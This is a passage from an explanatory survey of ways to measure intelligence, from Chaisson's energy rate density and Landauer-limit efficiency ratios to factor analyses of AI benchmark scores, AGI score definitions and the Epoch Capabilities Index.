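He also found an upper limit of about 10^5 watts per kilogram, or 10^9 erg/s/g. Systems above it, such as bombs and supernovae, do not last. His later paper, *Dissipative systems have a maximum energy rate density of 10^5 W/kg* (2024), suggests that the limit depends on how much heat and pressure a structure can withstand, and that it may also be a limit on complexity. But the Pentium II ran without destroying itself, even though Solis's figure for it is a hundred times the limit. Either the limit does not apply to small parts cooled by something else, or Solis's figure leaves out too much mass.

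Some researchers would combine energy with other measures. In the same issue of the *Journal of Big History* as Solis's article, Maximillian Barnett argues that a system becomes more complex when it gains a higher energy flow per gram, more parts with more varied connections, and new emergent properties. This would exclude the kettle, but Barnett accepts that researchers disagree about how to weight each element.

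### Chaisson's defence

Chaisson published his main defence in 2014 and 2015, before Solis and van Duin wrote, so he was answering earlier critics. He argues that every kind of system has an optimal range of energy flow. Too little starves it and too much destroys it, as when a star explodes. This explains why a bomb's high value does not make it a successful complex system. However, if the optimal range differs between kinds of system, a higher value is not always better, and comparing a brain's value with a jet's does not show which is doing better for its kind.

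Chaisson also expects outliers, since evolution depends on variation and no average describes every bird or star. This is a fair explanation for small deviations from the curve, but it is less convincing for *Azotobacter*, whose energy flow per gram is about 11,000 times that of the average plant. Chaisson points out that the bacterium uses very little energy when dormant. Solis replies that *E. coli* has no such dormant form and that plants can also lie dormant, as seeds.

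Chaisson finally argues that the general upward trend over 14 billion years matters more than any single value. He adds that when the values for a type of system level off, its complexity is growing more slowly, not declining. Even Solis expects energy rate density to agree broadly with the major steps in the history of the universe. But a trend across galaxies, plants and societies is of little use for comparing a raven with a mouse, and Chaisson finds no strong correlation between energy rate density and evolution among individual animal species.

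## Useful results per unit of energy

Energy rate density falls when engineers make a machine more efficient. Several recent proposals instead give more efficient systems higher scores. They divide what a system achieves by the energy it uses, or by an amount of information processing that requires a minimum amount of energy. The denominator in each proposal is a physical quantity, and the proposals differ mainly in the numerator.

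### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 in both cases. Two possible pasts now lead to the same present. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the difference must survive somewhere, and it ends up as heat in the surroundings. The least amount of heat is

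k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this gives

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10^-21 joules

One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures (1 / (2.87 × 10^-21)). The 20 watts that a human brain uses would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

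The limit applies only to steps that lose information. Flipping a bit between 0 and 1 loses no information, because flipping it again restores the original, so this step has no minimum energy requirement. In principle, a reversible computer, which never discards an intermediate result, could compute while releasing almost no heat, but only very slowly.

The limit also does not depend on what the bits are for. Erasing part of a proof requires the same minimum energy as erasing an equal number of random bits. A scale of intelligence therefore also needs some account of which results are useful.

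### Work per unit of information

Fagan (2025), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the work an agent does on its surroundings divided by the information it irreversibly processes:

intelligence = W / I

I is the information the agent loses by merging distinct states, as in Landauer's memory cell. Fagan measures it in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Resetting a cell that was equally likely to hold 0 or 1 loses one bit. If the cell had a 99% chance of holding 0, resetting it loses only 0.08 bits, or 0.056 nats.

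W includes much more than the work done by the agent's own muscles or motors. Fagan adds up all the energy dissipated in the surroundings within a chosen period, wherever the agent could have had an effect, and subtracts what would have dissipated if the agent had been passive. Someone who starts an avalanche by kicking a stone therefore gets credit for all of it, while someone who only watches gets none. Another version of the measure counts only work that serves a specified goal. Both versions use joules per nat.

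By the first version, a simple switch would be about a trillion times as intelligent as a mathematician in the following example. Suppose the switch uses one bit (0.693 nats) to release a 1,000-kilogram weight from a height of 10 metres. The falling weight delivers about 98,000 joules, so the switch scores 98,000 / 0.693, or about 141,000 joules per nat. Now suppose the mathematician's pen does 100 joules of work as she writes out a proof. Even if her brain erases only a billion bits in the process, which is probably far too few, she scores about 1.4 × 10^-7 joules per nat.

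Fagan can answer this because his notion of work includes the proof's later consequences. If engineers use the proof to design a better turbine, the mathematician gets credit for the turbine's effects. To match the switch, she would need credit for about 10^14 joules, which a large power station produces in a little over a day. A useful theorem could easily have effects of that size.

However, her score then depends on when someone calculates it. It might be almost zero after an hour and enormous after a century. If nobody ever applied her theorem, she would score far below the switch. The engineers would also get credit for the same turbine, since it would not exist without them either.

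The version with a goal handles the switch better. If the goal is to prove a theorem, dropping a weight contributes nothing, so the switch scores zero. But scoring the mathematician then requires assigning the proof a value in joules, and Fagan has no general rule for doing that.

### Task scores and watts

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, avoids this problem by measuring achievement with task scores. He divides a system's power by its intelligence, so a lower number is better:

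watts per intelligence = power / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

Each p is the system's performance on one task, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and each w is that task's weight. A system that uses 300 watts and has a weighted total of 0.75 needs 400 watts per unit of intelligence, while one that uses 20 watts and has a total of 0.4 needs 50. Perrier presents the weighted total as a practical substitute for Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, but both require someone to choose the weights.

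Perrier also derives a minimum for the ratio from the Landauer limit, but to do so he has to assume that a system's score is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations it performs. He argues that planning means imagining several futures and discarding most of them, and that a limited memory has to overwrite old contents. The assumption is plausible for ordinary computers, but he acknowledges that it is unclear how generally it holds. The minimum also depends on how much intelligence each irreversible operation can yield, which his theory does not specify.

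In *Intelligence per Watt*, researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI measured a similar ratio on real machines, accuracy divided by power (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). They tested more than 20 language models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. Of the roughly one million queries they used, nearly half were real messages to ChatGPT and most of the rest were reasoning questions. If a question had a known answer, the model had to match it. For chat messages, another language model judged whether the reply was at least as good as one from a much larger model. Software recorded the chip's power use every 50 milliseconds.

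The main comparison pairs the best small model of each year with a leading chip:

| Year | Model | Chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better chips. Accuracy per joule rose even more, 18-fold, because the newer chips also finish each query sooner.

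The choice between watts and joules can reverse a ranking. The table implies that GPT-OSS-120B used about 171 watts. A person whose brain uses 20 watts and who answered as many questions correctly would have more than eight times the model's accuracy per watt. But suppose the model took 10 seconds per question and the person took five minutes. The model would use 1,710 joules per question and the person 6,000, so the model would have 3.5 times the person's accuracy per joule.

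Neither ratio works as a measure of intelligence by itself, because a system can score well by using almost no energy. One test in the Stanford study has ten possible answers to each question, so random guessing is right about 10% of the time. A chip that guessed at random using a thousandth of a watt would have an accuracy per watt of 100, more than 20,000 times the 2025 figure in the table. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report success rates alongside the ratio, so such a case is easy to spot.

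The ratio also changes when the model stays the same. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip achieved 11 to 20 times the accuracy per joule when it handled 64 queries together instead of one at a time. This difference matters for their question of how much work personal computers could take over from data centres, but it does not reflect a difference in the model's intelligence.

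### Learning and control in bits per joule

Instead of using one score for everything, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, measure learning and control separately.

Their learning measure is the number of new bits an agent stores about the structure of its environment, divided by the energy it uses. Suppose a robot enters a maze with 16 equally likely layouts and identifies the correct one. It gains log₂(16), or 4 bits, so if it uses 8 joules, it learns 0.5 bits per joule. Storing the pattern of dust on the floor would not add to the total unless the test's designer counted the dust as part of the structure.

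The control measure is based on how many different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. A robot that can drive to any of eight rooms has log₂(8), or 3 bits of control, and a robot whose wheels spin uselessly has none. Dividing by the energy used gives, again, bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi intend this to measure what the robot's body makes possible, so a robot that always drives to the wrong room scores as high as one that drives to the right one.

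The paper describes the result as "a reproducible efficiency report rather than a universal intelligence score". An agent can be good at learning and poor at control, and the paper gives no way to convert one into the other. The numbers are comparable only if researchers use the same test, time limit and rules for counting energy.

Their worked example with real models shows how much depends on such choices. It uses two versions of the language model Pythia, one with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with a billion. A model that predicts text better can also compress it further. The smaller Pythia needs 3.44 bits for each token, a word or piece of a word, and the larger needs 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training it took an extra 4.4 × 10^9 joules:

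4.5 × 10^8 / (4.4 × 10^9) ≈ 0.1 bits per joule

The number of bits saved per joule is useful for comparing models on the same text, but it does not give a fixed distance from the physical limit, because it depends on how much text is used. The result here, 0.1 bits per joule, is more than 21 orders of magnitude below the Landauer figure of 3.5 × 10^20. With two billion tokens of text instead of one billion, the saving would have doubled and the result would have been 0.2 bits per joule, for the same two models and the same training.

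### What to include in the energy

All these ratios depend on the boundary within which energy is counted. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a careless choice of boundary can make bits per joule grow without limit. In their proof, an agent receives blank memory from outside the boundary.

Suppose an agent receives a million memory cells, all holding 0, and copies a million bits about its environment into them. Copying into a blank cell is reversible, so it requires no minimum amount of energy. If the agent works slowly enough to release only 10^-15 joules of heat, it has learned 10^21 bits per joule, almost three times the Landauer figure. It could raise the ratio without limit by working more slowly.

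This does not break the Landauer limit, because blanking the cells beforehand also uses energy. Blanking a million cells releases at least 2.9 × 10^-15 joules, and including that energy lowers the ratio to about 2.6 × 10^20, which is below the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend counting the energy used to prepare memory, and reporting the agent's speed as well as its efficiency.

Cooling is a similar case. At 3 K, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit is a hundredth of what it is at 300 K. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K into a room at 300 K, so the minimum total energy per bit is the same as without cooling.

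There is often no single correct boundary for deciding which energy to count. A person writing an essay uses 20 watts if only the brain counts. If the person's share of the world's energy use counts, the figure is about 2,600 watts, and the essay takes 130 times as much energy. This wider boundary includes the farms, schools and heating that most people need to be able to write essays, but also much that has nothing to do with writing. For an AI model, the boundary could be drawn around the chip, the building or the whole power supply.

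Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, counts the energy for training separately from the energy for use, and asks when the energy saved in use equals the energy used for training. If training takes 10^10 joules and then saves 500 joules on each query, this happens after 20 million queries. A model with a billion users would reach that number within days, but the same model with only a few thousand users might never reach it.

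Perrier also proves, for one model of how computers search for solutions, that the possible saving depends on how much information about a type of task the system already contains. Apart from a constant, ten bits allow at most a 2^10-fold, or roughly thousandfold, speed-up. The Landauer limit on the energy needed to store those ten bits is only about 3 × 10^-20 joules. The energy used in real training depends almost entirely on engineering.

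### Who supplies the goal

Someone still has to decide what the energy should be used for. Fagan refers to "externally specified goals", Perrier requires a list of weighted tasks, and Takahashi and Hayashi let the test's designer decide what is worth learning.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, compares these three proposals and objects that none of them counts only useful structure inside a system. He would count stored information only if it helps the system to predict or control something that matters for its goal. He tests this on a task where an agent sees two features, which could be the colour and the shape of a sign, and only the colour determines which action is safe. Three agents train for eight rounds:

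| What the agent stores | Useful bits | Bits erased in training | Useful bits per erasure | Success in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 100% |
| Colour and shape | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 54% |
| Shape | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0% |

The second agent stores more information than the first but performs worse. A measure that counted all stored information would give the second agent a higher score, so Djordjevic's filter is an improvement. He also separates learning efficiency from success, because otherwise a fully trained system that has stopped learning would look unintelligent.

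But if the shape determined which action was safe, the first and third agents would swap scores, even though their machinery, memories and energy use would be unchanged. Djordjevic accepts that the goal is "a parameter of the framework, not something derived from physics alone".

For living things, survival might serve as a goal that no observer has to choose. Djordjevic draws on a 2018 proposal by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who count the information a system needs to keep existing. This measure suits a bacterium that follows a chemical signal to food. It is less suited to the mathematician, whose proof probably does nothing to keep her alive, and it does not suit a chess program, which does nothing to maintain itself.

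### Adaptive control of energy

A less formal proposal defines intelligence as the adaptive control of energy through information. On this view, a system is more intelligent the better it uses information and feedback to direct energy and other resources towards its goals as conditions change, while keeping future options open. An explosion releases a lot of energy but directs none of it. A plant that grows deeper roots in dry soil directs a little energy fairly well. A farmer who saves seed for the next year does better still because she also keeps more choices for later.

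This definition covers plants, people and institutions without treating every large flow of energy as intelligent. One reply to the objection that such definitions confuse intelligence with power is that this one concerns how well a system directs energy, not how much it has. But there is no unit for measuring this, and comparing the plant with the farmer still requires deciding how much each of their goals counts.

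The condition about future options is doubtful too. Keeping options open is often wise, but a chess player who sees a forced win should take it, even though doing so ends the game.

The most useful part of the proposal is its distinction between intrinsic and effective intelligence. Intrinsic intelligence is how good a system's understanding and decisions are. Effective intelligence is how much energy and other resources the system can direct. If a company gives a language model a web browser, a budget and control of a laboratory, the model's effective intelligence rises, while its intrinsic intelligence may stay the same. A dictator has far more effective intelligence than an equally clever prisoner.

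Effective intelligence is close to what most people call power, so the original problem of how to measure intelligence remains for intrinsic intelligence. The line between the two is also unclear, since the stored reasoning that helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 could count as part of either.

### A ceiling on self-improvement

Some researchers expect AI systems to design better AI systems, which then design better ones. The Landauer limit is relevant to one part of this process, getting more useful results from each joule. An agent with a limited memory has to overwrite something old whenever it stores something new. Takahashi and Hayashi use this and earlier results on the physics of learning to derive that an agent which keeps reusing its memory at room temperature can learn at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat.

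*Bits per Joule*, a post about their paper, applies this result to rapid self-improvement. An AI system could not keep making its learning more energy-efficient forever, however clever it became. The limit would also apply to quantum computers, because they too have to prepare and reset their memory.

Computers are still far from the physical limits on useful results per unit of energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better chips could increase effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better software, about a hundredfold with the current kind of technology and about a millionfold if they came close to the Landauer limit. Reversible computing might allow still more. Better software could multiply effective compute by about another 10^13. The Landauer limit does not directly restrict that gain, since a better program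 can reach the same result with fewer erasures.

The limit also doesn't determine how quickly hardware could reach it, so any timeline depends on an assumed rate of progress. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at one doubling a year, or a little over three years at one every two months. *Brain Efficiency* similarly calculates that if the brain is a millionfold short of the practical limits, hardware could improve by that factor after matching the brain, perhaps over two decades at current rates, or much faster if AI systems sped up the research.

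Progress could slow for other reasons well before it reaches the physical limit. Takahashi and Hayashi point out that each additional joule of training already improves a model less than the one before. If a model's prediction error falls according to a power law with an exponent of 0.1, the benefit of one more joule is about 13 times smaller once training has used ten times as much energy. They attribute this to algorithms and engineering, since present systems are far from the physical limit.

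Developers can also use more energy, so a limit on efficiency does not set a limit on ability. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million human brains. It could run a system that needed a million times a brain's power, so AI systems need not approach the Landauer limit, or even the brain's efficiency, to surpass people.

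## Single scores for AI systems

Dividing results by joules still requires a score for the results. Developers test each new AI model on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with fixed marking rules. A single total would be easier to use than the dozens of percentages these tests produce. Psychologists defend total scores for people partly by pointing to the positive manifold in mental tests. Researchers have used factor analysis to look for the same pattern in benchmark results, with models in place of people.

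### Whether AI models have a general factor

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but one factor was not enough to describe the results. Three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word of a text, accounted for 82% of the variance. However, the study had almost as many tasks as models, and the three factors fitted the data poorly.

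Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors like those in CHC theory, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

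These two results conflict less than they seem to. The correlations between Burnell's three factors range from 0.22 to 0.51, so the three could share a general factor, as Thurstone's seven abilities do. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of benchmarks, which cover fewer aspects of ability than the tests psychologists took decades to develop.

Most later analyses found one dominant dimension. They include *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity.

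| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% for the first component, 97% for the first three |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
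| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% for one factor |

The percentages come from different methods and are not strictly comparable, but most of them are well above the figures for people.

Ilić and Gignac offer reasons why the correlations are so high. Models do not get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores very reliable. The average correlation fell to 0.63 among the six tests with 52 or fewer questions. The tests were also more alike than those in a good set of intelligence tests for humans. None of them measured spatial ability, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test.

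One general factor does not describe everything, however. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. The best structure combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. It scored 0.95 at predicting answers left out of the analysis, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a general factor alone scored 0.90. Separate factors without a general one predicted equally well but did not account for the correlations between benchmarks.

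### Size, training data and model families

A general factor in AI models may reflect how developers build them more than any single ability. Newer models are better at almost everything, so a sample spanning several years will produce high correlations even between unrelated skills. Krakauer removed the part of each score that release date predicted and analysed the rest. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so improvement over time explains only part of the pattern.

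Larger models also tend to do better on most tests. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, so differences in parameter count could account for about 29% (0.54 squared) of the differences in general ability. The relationship is closer within a model family, a set of models that one developer trains in the same way at different sizes. Ruan and colleagues found that the logarithm of the amount of calculation used in training accounted for more than 90% of the variation in their first component within each family.

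Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is a proxy for model size. Among 4,395 models and 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When Kearns included parameter count and allowed for the way scores flatten out near the top and bottom of a test, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But allowing for the flattening alone gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so including size cannot be what broke up the factor. A more direct check in the same thesis supports the weaker conclusion that size explains part of the correlation between tasks. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

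Most developers also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and they all know which benchmarks their customers and competitors watch. A developer who buys more data on law, medicine and programming will raise its models' scores on all three, even if skill in one doesn't help with the others.

Another problem is that leaderboards, as Hardy and colleagues point out, are full of slightly altered versions of a few base models, made by training a base model a little further, merging two models, or compressing one. Suppose a hundred people each release a variant of a strong model, and another hundred each release a variant of a weak one. On any two tests where the strong model does better, the 200 results form two tight clusters, and scores on the two tests correlate at nearly 1. The correlation is this high because the sample effectively contains only two cases, and a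 straight line passes through any two points.

Ilić and Gignac tried to avoid this problem by removing models with nearly identical results or similar names, which cut their sample from 3,862 to 591. Their results barely changed, so plain duplicates did not produce the general factor. But models with quite different names can still descend from the same base, so the 591 may amount to far fewer independent cases.

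*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, describes two worlds that would produce much the same correlations between benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately. They work on all of them because customers want them all, so the developers' budgets would be the common cause of the correlations.

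In Epoch AI's own data, the first component accounted for about half the variance. A second component, of borderline significance, favoured models that were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern was found in models from 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics by November 2026.

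*AGC-Bench* provides some opposing evidence. Its creativity factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance after the analysis removed differences in fluid reasoning. Creative tasks therefore share something besides reasoning, though that could still be model size or training data.

Krakauer believes that models have begun to specialise, but his evidence is weak. The first component accounted for only 64% of the variance among models released since September 2024, but there were just four models in that group. He also found that after he removed the first component from five benchmarks, the remaining parts of the scores had an average correlation of −0.24, but the method would produce roughly this result whatever the models were like. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to almost zero, and five such quantities have an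 average correlation of about −1/4.

The analyses show that a model's score on one benchmark is a good guide to its rank on others, but not that its abilities are even. As with people, correlations reflect only differences between those tested, so the general factor would be just as strong if every model were excellent at mathematics and very poor at remembering a conversation from the week before. To detect such a gap, researchers have to compare models with something else, such as people.

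### An average of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts ten broad abilities from CHC theory and tests each with tasks like those psychologists give to people. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

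| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%. Neither total shows how uneven the model was. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new information, a combination that is extremely rare in people. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged", which is why they publish the separate scores.

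CHC theory supplies the list of abilities but not their weights. The theory describes how people's abilities vary together, which does not imply that speed and reasoning each make up a tenth of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on long-term storage would get 9 points from the two abilities, as if speed could make up for being unable to retain anything.

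The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so the score doesn't measure how far a system exceeds that level. GPT-5 already had the maximum 10 points for mathematics, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not have scored higher, even though it later proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### Penalising imbalance

Other kinds of average give less credit to uneven systems. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Suppose one system scores 50 on all ten abilities, and another scores 55 on nine and 5 on the last:

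| | Ten scores of 50 | Nine scores of 55 and one of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 43 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 27.5 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these averages in one formula:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. Using the first version of Hendrycks's scores, he gets 24% for GPT-5 instead of 58%, and 7% for GPT-4 instead of 27%.

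GPT-5's score of 0 for storing memories makes its whole geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth, which he describes as too small to matter. But the size of the replacement greatly affects the result, even though no test of memory could distinguish between a hundredth, a thousandth, a millionth and a billionth. With the scores in the table above, GPT-5's geometric mean is 31% if the replacement is a thousandth, 15% if it is a millionth and 8% if it is a billionth. With a replacement of a hundredth, Fourati's overall score for GPT-5 would rise to about 36%.

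The score is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. If GPT-5 went from 0 to 30% on storing memories and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%.

Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, so a system is limited by its weakest one. This is sometimes true, but Henry Molaison, who could hardly store new memories yet did well on an IQ test, is a counterexample. Someone with no long-term storage and full marks for everything else would score 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, but 25% on Fourati's geometric mean, which replaces the zero with a small positive number. The first score seems closer to what people mean by intelligence, although someone hiring an assistant for a year might prefer the second.

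Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test, where its best version scored about 18%. The similarity is weak support, because a test score depends on how hard the puzzles are. Within about a year, the winning competition entry scored 91.25% on the same test.

A system with 100% on every ability scores 100% whichever average is used. Hendrycks and Fourati therefore agree on what would count as AGI, though they disagree about how far GPT-5 was from it.

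Both sets of scores are out of date, since later models have overtaken GPT-5, but people still describe the newer models as uneven. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, developers replace it with a harder one, so models released a few years apart may have no benchmark in common, which makes them hard to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this problem by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which resembles one that exam boards use to compare students who took different tests.

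Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its value on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model took both and scored 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts the third model 22 points above the easy test and 22 points below the hard one. The new model is therefore 44 points ahead of the old one, although they took different tests. In practice, a program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of uncertainty for each.

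The index includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about the model's ability. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra.

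One point is a twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so Fable 5.2's 24-point lead over GPT-5 is slightly larger than GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As with IQ, the scale has no true zero, and the claim that points are equal at every level depends on an assumption, here that scores follow the curve in the formula.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a value means little by itself and publishes curves for converting it into expected scores. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show how much the meaning of a point varies. WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores, which can differ from a model's actual results:

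| Index value | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 23% | 4% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 87% | 99% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | 99.8% |

The last two models are five points apart, which corresponds to a difference of about four percentage points on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI. Measuring the gap between such models accurately requires harder benchmarks.

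The case for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. It also cautions that correlations are higher for benchmarks whose results span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. When benchmarks rank models from different years in the same order, that is good evidence of overall progress. It is less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month, because their strengths may differ more than their overall scores.

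The index also leaves out whatever the benchmarks do not test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the group expects of an employee. The formula does not include price, speed or energy use, so a model that takes a day to produce each answer could get the same score as one that takes a second.

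People do not fit easily on this scale, because each benchmark's difficulty depends on how AI models perform, and people find different things hard. In spring 2026 leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games ordinary testers could play, while the same models answered science questions that most adults could not. A typical adult's results would imply a very high value on ARC-AGI-3 and a low one on the science questions. The chess program could not get a value, because it cannot attempt the tests.

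### Profiles instead of totals

Some researchers prefer to report each ability separately. Zhou and colleagues (2025) rate the questions in a benchmark before they rate the models. A language model uses written rubrics to score thousands of questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field, each on a scale that starts at 0. A system's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

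Two models can both score 60% on a science exam even if one fails the questions that require obscure facts and the other fails those that require a long chain of reasoning. Unlike the total score, a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses shows this difference, and it also helps predict which model will do better on a new exam that requires few facts but a lot of reasoning.

These scales avoid one weakness of factor analysis. A general factor depends on which models are in the sample, and adding a hundred variants of one model can change it. A demand rating stays the same whichever models take the test, and researchers can use it to describe a single system. The ratings do depend on the rubrics, though, and someone had to settle on 18 scales and define each level.

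Google DeepMind's cognitive framework (2026) also produces a profile, but it compares systems with people. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition, and measures a system's performance on each against the range of human performance. The result is easier to interpret than a level of demand, but less informative once a system outperforms everyone in the comparison group.

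Even with a profile of each model's abilities, ranking two models with different strengths requires deciding how much weight to give each ability. This is much easier for a particular job than for intelligence in general. A law firm choosing a model to check contracts can give reading and memory a high weight and music none, and a recording studio can use the same profile with those weights reversed.

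## Whether the definition matters for forecasting

Someone who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 has to describe an event that people will recognise when it happens, and small changes to the description can move the predicted date by decades. A law firm can choose an AI model without defining intelligence, because it knows which job it wants done.

### Every task and every occupation

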